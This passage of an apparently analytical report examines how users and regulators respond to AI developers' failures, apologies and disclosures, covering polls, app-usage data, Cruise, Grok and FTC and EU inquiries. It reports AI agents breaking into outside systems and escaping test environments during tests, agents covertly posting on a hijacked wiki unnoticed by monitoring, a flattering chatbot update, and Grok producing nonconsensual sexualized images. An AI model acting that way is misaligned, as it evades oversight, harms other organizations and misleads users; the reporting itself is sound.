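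The Rutgers survey came closest to measuring a reaction, because OpenAI made its admission midway through the interviews. If the researchers interviewed people at a steady rate, about 2,900 answered before July 21 and 2,200 on or after it. Groups of that size would fairly reliably reveal a difference of about four percentage points. However, the published results combine all four weeks, so readers can't compare answers from before and after the admission.

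Even if the researchers split the data by date, they would have to check whether the two groups were alike. They used an online sample with quotas for age, race and region instead of selecting people at random, and people who respond in the first week may differ from those who respond in the last. Hugging Face had also disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI's admission, so some of the earlier group already knew about it. The question was about AI acting in the public interest, and people could answer it without thinking of OpenAI.

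In Navigator's polls, AI's net favorability rose ten points between September and October, from −9 to +1, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in trust. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a shift of up to about eight points, so the rise was probably real but may have been much smaller than ten.

The rise may also have been a recovery from an unusually bad September. Among Republicans, net favorability was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, it was +10, −10 and +12 in the same months. In September, AI leaders called for a slowdown amid warnings about the technology's dangers. Later that month, President Trump hosted an AI summit and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", although 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the order. OpenAI had published its full account of the break-in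 in August, before the September poll, so the account is unlikely to explain a rise that came after that poll.

By November, only a third of Americans had confidence in tech leaders, fewer than for any other group Pew asked about. Tech leaders include people who run social networks and online stores, so this figure doesn't measure trust in AI developers alone, and a single figure can't show a decline. In Britain, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people were not fans of AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

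### Why people use what they distrust

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in April 2025. By February 2026 it had 900 million, according to the Chinese technology news report *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (IT之家, 2026). In September 2026, two months after admitting to the break-in, OpenAI announced it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly.

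Distrust and use of AI could rise together in different groups, with skeptics staying away while enthusiasts use it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) partly supports this. In November 2025, 80% of daily users trusted information from AI at least somewhat, compared with 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

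Many users are unhappy, however. Navigator found that 35% of people with an unfavorable view of AI used it anyway. If that figure refers to weekly use, the share of weekly users who dislike AI is:

0.45 × 0.35 / 0.56 = 0.28

Among all adults, 45% have an unfavorable view of AI and 56% use it weekly, so more than a quarter of regular users dislike it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI.

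Usefulness probably explains much of this. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults used chatbots, so roughly six in ten users thought chatbots made them more productive.

Job requirements explain part of the rest. Rutgers found that 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it, so perhaps seven in ten of those who used it at work had little choice. But 68% of all adults used it for personal purposes, which employers rarely require.

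Habit seems to keep people with the same company. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), part of a monthly series on app use, reports that 86% of American users regularly used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026. In three of the four app combinations Apptopia examined, people who downloaded a second app kept using it but spent more time than before in the first.

A lack of alternatives is a weaker explanation for why people stay with ChatGPT, because Gemini, Claude and Copilot do much the same things. But it may help explain why people keep using AI at all. Someone who thinks every AI company is dishonest gains little by switching, and giving up chatbots would mean losing a tool they find useful.

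People may also distrust the company less than the polls suggest when they are thinking about its product. In Morning Consult's American data from spring 2026, ChatGPT's net trust score was 18 points and OpenAI's was about 9. Part of the gap comes from unfamiliarity, since 44% of adults had no opinion of OpenAI. Navigator found that 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman. An apology in Altman's name may therefore mean little to the many ChatGPT users who have no opinion of him.

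These explanations can all be true at once, and the surveys do not show how much each one matters. To find out, a pollster would have to ask distrustful users why they stay and then see what they do when one reason disappears, such as when an employer stops requiring a product.

### When users left ChatGPT

Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a deal that would effectively replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified settings. Some social media users called on people to abandon ChatGPT, a movement that became known as QuitGPT.

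Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, describes the reaction using data from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. On Saturday, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on Friday. One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775%. By Monday, Claude had for the first time passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads.

The effect on ChatGPT's use was much smaller. Its daily American users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

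ChatGPT's share of users was also falling before the Pentagon deal. Among the seven leading chatbot apps in the United States, its share of daily users fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, an average of 2.5 points a month, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Apptopia put its share at 38.7% in March and 38.1% in April. ChatGPT therefore lost 3.9 points in the two months after the deal, less than the 5 points it would have lost at the earlier rate.

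Claude's gain was more striking, and some of it lasted. Claude's share rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March and 13.1% in April, by Apptopia's count. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) measures the visits that chatbots send to other websites. Claude's share of these rose from 1.37% in February to 2.91% in March, then slipped to 2.66% in April as the QuitGPT wave subsided. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in March and April found that weekly use of Claude rose from 3.0% to 4.3% of American adults, the only statistically significant increase among the AI services covered.

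Some ChatGPT users seem to have split their time between ChatGPT and Claude instead of leaving. In Apptopia's later study, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. This was the only pairing in the study in which people spent less time in their old app after downloading a new one.

### Disputes over principle compared with malfunctions

Users objected to OpenAI's decision to make the Pentagon deal, which involved no malfunction. Those who opposed military use of AI could see the deal as an integrity violation. Other users will have approved of it or not cared. If perceived integrity violations drive away more users than malfunctions do, fewer users should leave after technical failures.

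ChatGPT's share of website referrals in Statcounter's data fell from 84.21% in April 2025, the month of the flattering update, to 79.79% in May. Microsoft Copilot's share rose from 0.23% to 5.18% over the same period, which is more than enough to account for the drop. Copilot's gain, whether it came from a new product feature or a change in how Copilot links to websites, is a more likely cause than disgust at flattery. ChatGPT's share had recovered to 82.65% by July.

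The Hugging Face break-in caused no obvious loss of users either. According to Apptopia, chatbot apps other than Meta AI were flat or lost American users in July 2026, and ChatGPT was still first in Apptopia's September brief. People had less reason to leave because the models had misbehaved in an internal test rather than in users' conversations. Copilot lost 84% of its daily American users between March and July, before Microsoft merged it with another app. That drop was far larger than any of ChatGPT's, and Apptopia mentions no scandal behind it.

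Grok's growth is a problem for the theory. According to Fortune (2026), its market share rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in about a year, a period that included all of its scandals from February to November 2025. Many people saw these scandals as matters of integrity, yet new users more than made up for any who left. Grok's daily American users fell by 28.2% between April and June 2026, mostly because casual users left, but this was months after the scandals, and Apptopia does not attribute the drop to them.

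The difference may lie in the choice users had. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused a demand and OpenAI, which had a similar product, accepted a deal, so people could act on their principles without giving up chatbots. Anthropic had also recently made it easier to import a chatbot's memory of its user into Claude. Switching to a rival offers less protection after a malfunction that might happen to any chatbot, and experiments on spillover suggest that people then doubt the rival too. One well-documented boycott is too little evidence to tell how much users were reacting against OpenAI's conduct and how much they were attracted by Anthropic's.

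### Why polls cannot isolate an apology's effect

Suppose a poll finds that trust in a developer rose by three points in the month after it apologized. The apology's effect is the difference between that rise and the change that would have happened without the apology, which nobody observes. Trust might have risen by five points anyway as the story faded, in which case the apology reduced the gain by two points.

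Several things besides apologies were affecting what people told pollsters about AI companies in 2026. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade rose from 73% to 79% in a year. In Morning Consult's survey, 29% agreed that AI companies waste resources such as electricity and water, a common complaint about data centers. Party loyalty was also moving Democrats' and Republicans' views in opposite directions.

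Comparing a developer with its competitors removes some of these influences, since fears about jobs affect them all. In the year to April 2026, which included the flattering update, lawsuits over suicides and the Pentagon deal, OpenAI's net trust fell by 2.2 points in Morning Consult's data. The other nine brands lost an average of 1.3 points, but Gemini's six-point gain accounts for the difference. Without Gemini, the other eight lost an average of 2.2 points, the same as OpenAI.

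But the comparison would understate the damage from OpenAI's failures if they also made people suspicious of its competitors, because the drop in the competitors' scores would look like part of a general trend. The result also depends on whether Gemini is included, and neither choice is obviously correct.

Trust depends partly on local conditions. Over the same year, ChatGPT's net trust fell by 1.4 points in the United States but rose by 8.2 in Brazil and 9.9 in India, although its developer had withdrawn the same update and published the same explanations in all three countries. News coverage of the failures may have been heavier in the United States, or Indians and Brazilians may have been more hopeful about the technology to begin with.

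Developers usually take several corrective actions at once, so a before-and-after poll measures the combined effect of the failure, the whole response and any other news from that period.

### A survey that could measure it

In a better design, researchers would recruit a panel of randomly selected adults before any failure and ask them the same questions about named developers at regular intervals. They would ask separately about ability, benevolence and integrity, and separately about the company and its chatbot. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) concerns companies' ability to control their models and prevent their use for hacking. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) is more general, and someone could answer it with either competence or honesty in mind.

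Once a failure became public, the researchers would divide the panel into groups at random. One group would read a short news report of the failure followed by neutral text. Each of the other groups would read the same report followed by the developer's apology, technical explanation or promise of specific changes. Random assignment would make the groups, on average, equally worried about jobs, annoyed by data centers and partisan, so any reliable difference in trust between them would come from the statements.

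The panel would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in trust from 33% to 37%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.37 × 0.63) / 0.04² ≈ 2,200

Four groups would require nearly 9,000 people, considerably more than took part in Pew's February survey. Testing combinations, such as an apology with a promise, would require even more people.

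Researchers should repeat the questions after a week and again after two or three months, because the experiments with robots suggest that an explanation's benefit can take time to appear. With participants' permission, they could also record how much each person uses each chatbot. If a statement raised trust or use without changing the other, that would show how far the two are separate. To find out whether failures matter more when people see them as violations of integrity, researchers could repeat the study after different failures and ask each participant whether the company had been careless or dishonest.

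Some participants would already have seen the real apology, which would make the difference between the groups harder to detect, so the survey should start within a day or two and ask what participants have heard. Reading a statement because a survey requires it also differs from coming across a headline, and most users may never read a developer's statement. A second experiment could send a random half of the panel a link to the statement and leave them free to ignore it. This would measure the effect of publicizing an apology as well as the effect of reading one.

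## How regulators react to failures and to assurances

Unlike users, who can leave or keep using a product without giving a reason, regulators have to keep dealing with an AI developer they distrust, usually more closely than before. They also have to explain their decisions to courts, legislators and the press. No pollster measured officials' trust in the cases below, so this section infers it from their actions.

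### How a regulator's trust differs from a user's

An agency shows trust in a developer by not checking its claims. If officials accept the developer's summary of its own safety tests, they make themselves and the public vulnerable to the developer's mistakes and lies. Demanding the raw results or sending in their own experts makes them less vulnerable, so they need less trust. A regulator's trust is easier to observe than a user's because inspections and demands for documents leave a record. That record can mislead, because an agency with only ten inspectors may check very little even if it trusts no developer.

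Regulators can also compel evidence, which makes a false denial much riskier than it was for the accountant in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The people judging her depended on someone else's audit, whereas a regulator both investigates and judges. Regulators can also punish companies for refusing to answer. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warns companies that they face fines if they do not answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time.

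Regulators have to justify leniency more than users do. An official who restores a permit must defend that decision if the system then hurts someone, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost by keeping a safe system off the market for another six months. Officials therefore have a reason to restore trust later than the evidence alone warrants. They can also face pressure to restore it sooner, for example when a government wants to attract an industry or depends on it for technology.

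Procedure also slows punishment. Before Ofcom can find that a company broke the law, it has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

### What regulators withdraw and how they give it back

The simplest way for a regulator to stop a company is to withdraw a permit it needs to operate. Most countries don't require a permit to release a chatbot, so authorities that want to stop a chatbot have to block access to it instead.

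A regulator can also stop letting a company certify that its own products meet the rules. In 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped letting Boeing certify individual 737 MAX aircraft as fit to fly and gave the work to its own inspectors. In September 2025 it gave part of that authority back, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

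Restoring trust in stages limits the damage if the company doesn't deserve it, and each stage produces evidence for the next. A robotaxi company, for instance, can test its cars with a human safety driver, then without one, and then with paying passengers. If the cars do badly with a safety driver present, the regulator learns this at little risk to the public. The method works less well for dishonesty, because a company that hides its incidents will look equally good at every stage unless the regulator can find out about them without relying on the company.

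### Cruise's crash and its account of the crash

The robotaxi company Cruise, owned by General Motors, had a competence failure and what officials treated as an integrity failure within about a day. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the company's own review, as summarized by Government Fleet, the Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull the car over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

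The next day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended at the car's first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had proactively shared the full video with its regulators.

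On October 24, the California DMV suspended the two permits that allowed Cruise to run cars without a human driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gave two reasons: the vehicles were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV limited the suspension to driverless operation, which the failure had called into question, and let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver.

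Other authorities acted over the following year:

| Consequence | Authority | Tied to the crash or the account |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of driverless permits (October 2023) | California DMV | Both |
| Recall of 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision (November 2023) | Cruise, through the federal recall process | Crash |
| $112,500 penalty (2024) | California Public Utilities Commission | Account |
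| $1.5 million penalty and a corrective action plan (September 2024) | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Account |
| $500,000 criminal fine and three-year deferred prosecution (November 2024) | US Justice Department | Account |

All three fines were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them. The NHTSA penalty concerned its crash reports, and CarPro notes that Cruise also had to submit a plan for complying with the agency's reporting rules. The criminal charge was for giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). A deferred prosecution agreement, like the one Claims Journal (2024) describes, is another way to restore trust conditionally, because prosecutors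 file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to certain terms.

It is harder to tell whether the DMV suspended Cruise for the omission or for the car's dangerous behavior, because the missing footage was evidence of both. The suspension came three weeks after the collision and 11 days after the DMV saw the rest of the video, which fits either explanation. If Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, the DMV might have suspended it sooner on safety grounds alone.

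The omission also cast doubt on Cruise's other crash reports, because regulators see very few crashes themselves and learn about most of them from the company. The DMV similarly objected that the omission had hindered its ability to evaluate Cruise's cars. A software fix can correct how a car responds to a collision, but it gives officials no reason to believe the company's next crash report.

There is some doubt about how deliberate the omission was. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video for officials but internet problems had interfered. The employees also had not pointed out the dragging. This may have been partly incompetence, but Cruise later admitted in the criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence the investigation. Regulators had also asked for a full account, so Cruise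 could have described the dragging if it knew that part of the video had not played.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for General Motors. Losing the permits mattered far more, because Cruise could not run its service in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition, before California let Cruise's driverless cars return. Cruise might have failed even with its permits, but it spent its last year trying to regain permission while competitors carried passengers.

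### Grok's sexualized images

In the Cruise case, officials waited for evidence before restoring any permissions. Several governments acted much faster in January 2026, when people were using Grok to generate sexualized images of real people without their consent, including images of children. Grok had already caused several scandals in 2025, so officials had reason to doubt xAI's assurances.

On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, according to Business Today (2026). Malaysia and the Philippines also blocked it. In Britain, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of the social network X on January 12. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes this inquiry under the UK's Online Safety Act and a European one under the EU's Digital Services Act.

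In response, X let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's account on the platform. In mid-January, it announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Malaysian officials met with X on January 21 and lifted their block on Grok two days later. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator's reason, that X had "confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented". The Philippines also lifted its block, according to ContentAsia. Indonesia followed on February 1, three weeks after cutting off access, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

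Indonesia attached conditions to Grok's return. In VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*, a ministry official says that X submitted a written commitment with concrete steps and that the ministry could evaluate compliance at any time. Officials also warned that new violations could lead to another ban, according to CADE's *Grok back online in Indonesia*.

Outside tests suggest that the new safeguards were still not fully effective when these governments restored access. On the day of the Malaysian meeting, Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that an overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content a think tank analyzed from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That finding doesn't show how many of the people depicted were real or had objected, so it is weak evidence about the specific abuse that led to the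 blocks.

Nine reporters tested Grok more directly for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They asked it for sexualized images of people and in many cases warned it that the subjects did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in one round and 29 of 43 in a later one. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance.

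X may still have kept its literal promise. Its announced curbs applied to Grok's public output on X, and the reporters found that the chatbot itself would still produce the images. Some of xAI's promises in 2025 had been similarly narrow. A regulator can avoid this problem more easily than a user because it can write the terms. Malaysia could have required Grok to refuse, say, 95% of a set of test prompts on every product where it was available, instead of asking whether X had installed safeguards.

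Reuters published its results on February 3, after all three countries had restored access, so officials could not have read them before deciding. They could have run a similar test themselves, since it needed no special access. Some may have done so without announcing it, but they publicly cited the company's confirmations and commitments as their reasons.

The blocks were more effective as a threat. Anyone can check whether a chatbot produces such images, so a violation was likely to be detected, and Indonesia had just shown it would impose a heavy penalty. It could also block the chatbot again with little disruption, because its citizens had other chatbots to use. In that situation, officials can accept a commitment without trusting the company much.

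Ofcom took longer to reach a provisional decision than Indonesia took to impose a penalty, negotiate and reopen access. In *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom said that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI and that its investigation was continuing. The British process is better suited to establishing what X knew and when, though a block like Indonesia's can stop harm more quickly.

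### The American demands for evidence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Its inquiry began in the summer of 2026, around the time the two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) broke the story, and an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

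On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson confirmed this to Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them. The agency has said it will send demands to more organizations. A subpoena is a legally enforceable request for evidence, not an accusation, and the FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

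The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised strong controls over its models while its engineers were reporting that the controls had failed, the agency could compare the advertising with the engineers' reports.

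The FTC can therefore obtain evidence that was off limits to the outside investigators OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face break-in. For example, its lawyers could question an executive under oath about why staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

Consumer law fits these incidents poorly because the agents harmed other organizations during internal tests, and no customer had bought the product involved. The FTC may have to rely on what the companies told customers about safety in general, or on other incidents. American states have started their own inquiries, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

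Regulators may also have reasons besides distrust for scrutinizing a company heavily. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government attention, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. The demand arrived on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its safeguards. An outsider therefore can't infer from the inquiry's intensity alone that the FTC considers Anthropic less trustworthy than OpenAI, though none of this shows that the inquiry is political.

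### The European Commission's questions

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission first used that power in late August, its technology chief, Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It asked more than 30 AI companies about safety and security but did not name them, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

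OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. If so, the office gave the companies a chance to explain themselves with evidence of their own choosing before it made formal requests. The requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission says that on October 9 it also convened its panel of independent experts for a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

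On December 4, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson did not confirm this, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

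Opening proceedings would put the companies at risk of a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It would also give them the right to see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings, under procedural rules that have been in force since August 10 and are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules also govern how proceedings close, so a company that satisfied the Commission would get a formal end to the matter, which it can't get from the public.

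The legal basis is in dispute. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested when they escaped, so some lawyers think the law doesn't cover the incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may find that the companies behaved badly but be unable to punish them.

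### Whether candor earns leniency

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, and both now face inquiries on two continents. Other developers may conclude that they should keep quiet. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this risk, arguing that as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

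The best evidence that candor can earn leniency comes from environmental law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives certain penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a company was policing itself, and shifted enforcement away from companies that had reported. Those companies later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that the regulators' trust was warranted.

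The program seems to have worked partly because of threats. Short and Toffel's earlier article, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they were given immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. So a regulator that wants candor may need to inspect companies as well as reward them.

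Critics of the EPA program worry that a company could confess to small faults to draw attention away from a large one. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that companies mostly reported minor violations, such as paperwork failures. Similarly, an AI developer might publish every odd remark its chatbot makes but not disclose that a model had tried to escape.

A company gains by reporting a violation when reporting costs less than the expected penalty for hiding it. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 100, which the regulator cuts to 25 for companies that report themselves. A company that hides the violation and gets caught pays 200, because the concealment is a second offense. Reporting is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is above 25/200, or 12.5%. If reporting also brings an investigation and bad publicity that cost the company 50, the threshold rises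 to 75/200, or 37.5%. With those added costs and no discount, the threshold is 150/200, or 75%, so a company that thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught will hide the violation.

AI developers may have a low chance of getting caught. Unlike a chemical leak that kills fish downstream, an escape from a test environment may leave no trace that outsiders recognize. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and exchanged messages on it for two months, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had detected it.

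That case also tests how regulators respond to late disclosure. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, though Reuters established that its leaders had known for weeks. The company then filed a report with the Commission. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but a spokesperson would not disclose when OpenAI had reported this one. He stressed that such reports must be precise about what the company will change. The Commission can fine developers for supplying incomplete information, which makes a partial confession like Cruise's riskier.

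The Commission has tried to make reporting incidents less risky. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's guidance, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps with liability, but it doesn't promise lower penalties or stop officials from using a report to decide whom to investigate.

Penalizing companies for problems they disclose can discourage them from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, it has a reason to do them badly or not at all. For example, a developer could avoid having to disclose problems in its agents' network traffic by never checking it.

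It is too early to tell how regulators will treat candid AI developers. The Commission questioned more than 30 companies and reportedly plans to investigate two, both of which had disclosed break-ins. The break-ins themselves may have mattered more than the disclosure. A fair comparison would need a developer that hid a similar incident and was later found out.

Cruise is the closest case to that comparison, and it shows the penalties for concealment more clearly than any reward for candor. A full account on October 3 would have removed the grounds for all three fines. It would not have made the cars safer, and the DMV could still have suspended them. For a company in that position, the benefit of honesty is that officials will believe its later evidence that the fault is fixed.

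Individual officials may find it hard to offer more than that, since they would have to defend their leniency if the company failed again. The EPA program avoids this problem because its discount is a published policy. A company knows the terms before it confesses, and the official who grants the reduction applies a rule instead of taking a personal risk on the company's character.

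## Turning promises into obligations that outsiders can check

Outsiders don't have to take a developer's word if they can check what it does. But people mostly demand these checks when they distrust an industry, so a developer that wins back trust may also weaken the case for inspecting it.

### How voluntary steps can weaken demand for regulation

Suppose the company in the medical advice case apologizes, adds a safety test and persuades its competitors to add one too. Legislators who had planned to require outside testing may decide that the companies have solved the problem, even though no outsider knows whether the tests work.

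Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, looked for this effect in environmental policy. They ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand regulation. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programs and measured how this affected support for government rules. The study covered six issues, according to its *Supporting Information* (2018). Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in an industry had joined.

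Malhotra explained the strategy in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). Companies may do more than the law requires to convince citizens, activists and politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary. Suppose a strict law would cost an industry $10 billion and a voluntary program costs $1 billion. Even if the program makes nobody safer, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the law by more than 10 percentage points.

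Later research casts some doubt on the effect. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an experiment in which voluntary efforts did not reduce support for regulation. The researchers then turned to insecticides that harm bees because they thought people would have less fixed opinions about an obscure subject. Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect on this issue.

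By late 2026, AI was a well-known public issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Nine days later, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Demand for regulation continued after the signing. In November, a spokesperson for the Democrats' Senate leader said AI would be a top priority for the new majority. But demand might have been stronger without the accord.

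Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues with AI companies. A researcher could do so by describing the accord to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone whether they want a law. Varying the number of signatories in the description would show whether the near-unanimity condition holds. The accord might nearly meet that condition, because it covers most of the leading American developers, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

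### How distrust can block regulation

Distrust can also prevent oversight, especially if a developer proposes it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development and letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He followed with an outline for legislation in November. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent the rules to its own advantage.

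The suspicion is reasonable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A rule that limits how fast the whole industry can advance would tend to protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Compliance costs can also favor large companies. A $20 million annual audit would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but would cost a start-up with $40 million half of its revenue.

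However, a company's motive for proposing a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good. Karpf's distrust raised the question of whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, which supports more government control, while Sacks's objection supports rejecting the plan. If politicians dismiss every rule that a developer supports, developers could block a rule they dislike by endorsing it.

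A better test is how much the rule would burden the company that proposed it. A government power to block training runs would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals. Exempting small companies would address much of the objection about costs. Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026, with obligations only for developers above certain thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

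### Rewriting a vague promise

After a failure, developers often promise something like "we will improve our testing". Nobody could show that a company had broken this promise, because a faster or cheaper test would also be an improvement. The company in the medical advice case could promise this instead:

> From April 1, 2027, we will not release an update to our chatbot until it passes a test of 2,000 simulated conversations about stopping prescribed medicine. An update passes if no more than 10 replies encourage a user to stop without consulting a doctor. A laboratory that the health regulator chooses will write the conversations, keep them secret from us and score the replies. The laboratory will publish every result within 14 days, without needing our approval. If we release an update that has not passed, we will withdraw it within 48 hours and forfeit the $50 million we have deposited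 with the regulator.

The developer promises to hold back an update until it passes a test, not just to run the test. That matters if the original failure happened because managers overruled a test, since they could overrule a new one just as easily.

The deadline gives outsiders a date after which they can call the company late. Without one, a company that hasn't started can claim that it still intends to. It also matters who suffers if time runs out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which a government agency would test models before release, but developers could release them anyway if the agency didn't finish in time. A developer could then benefit from sending its documents late, whereas the rewritten promise makes the company wait.

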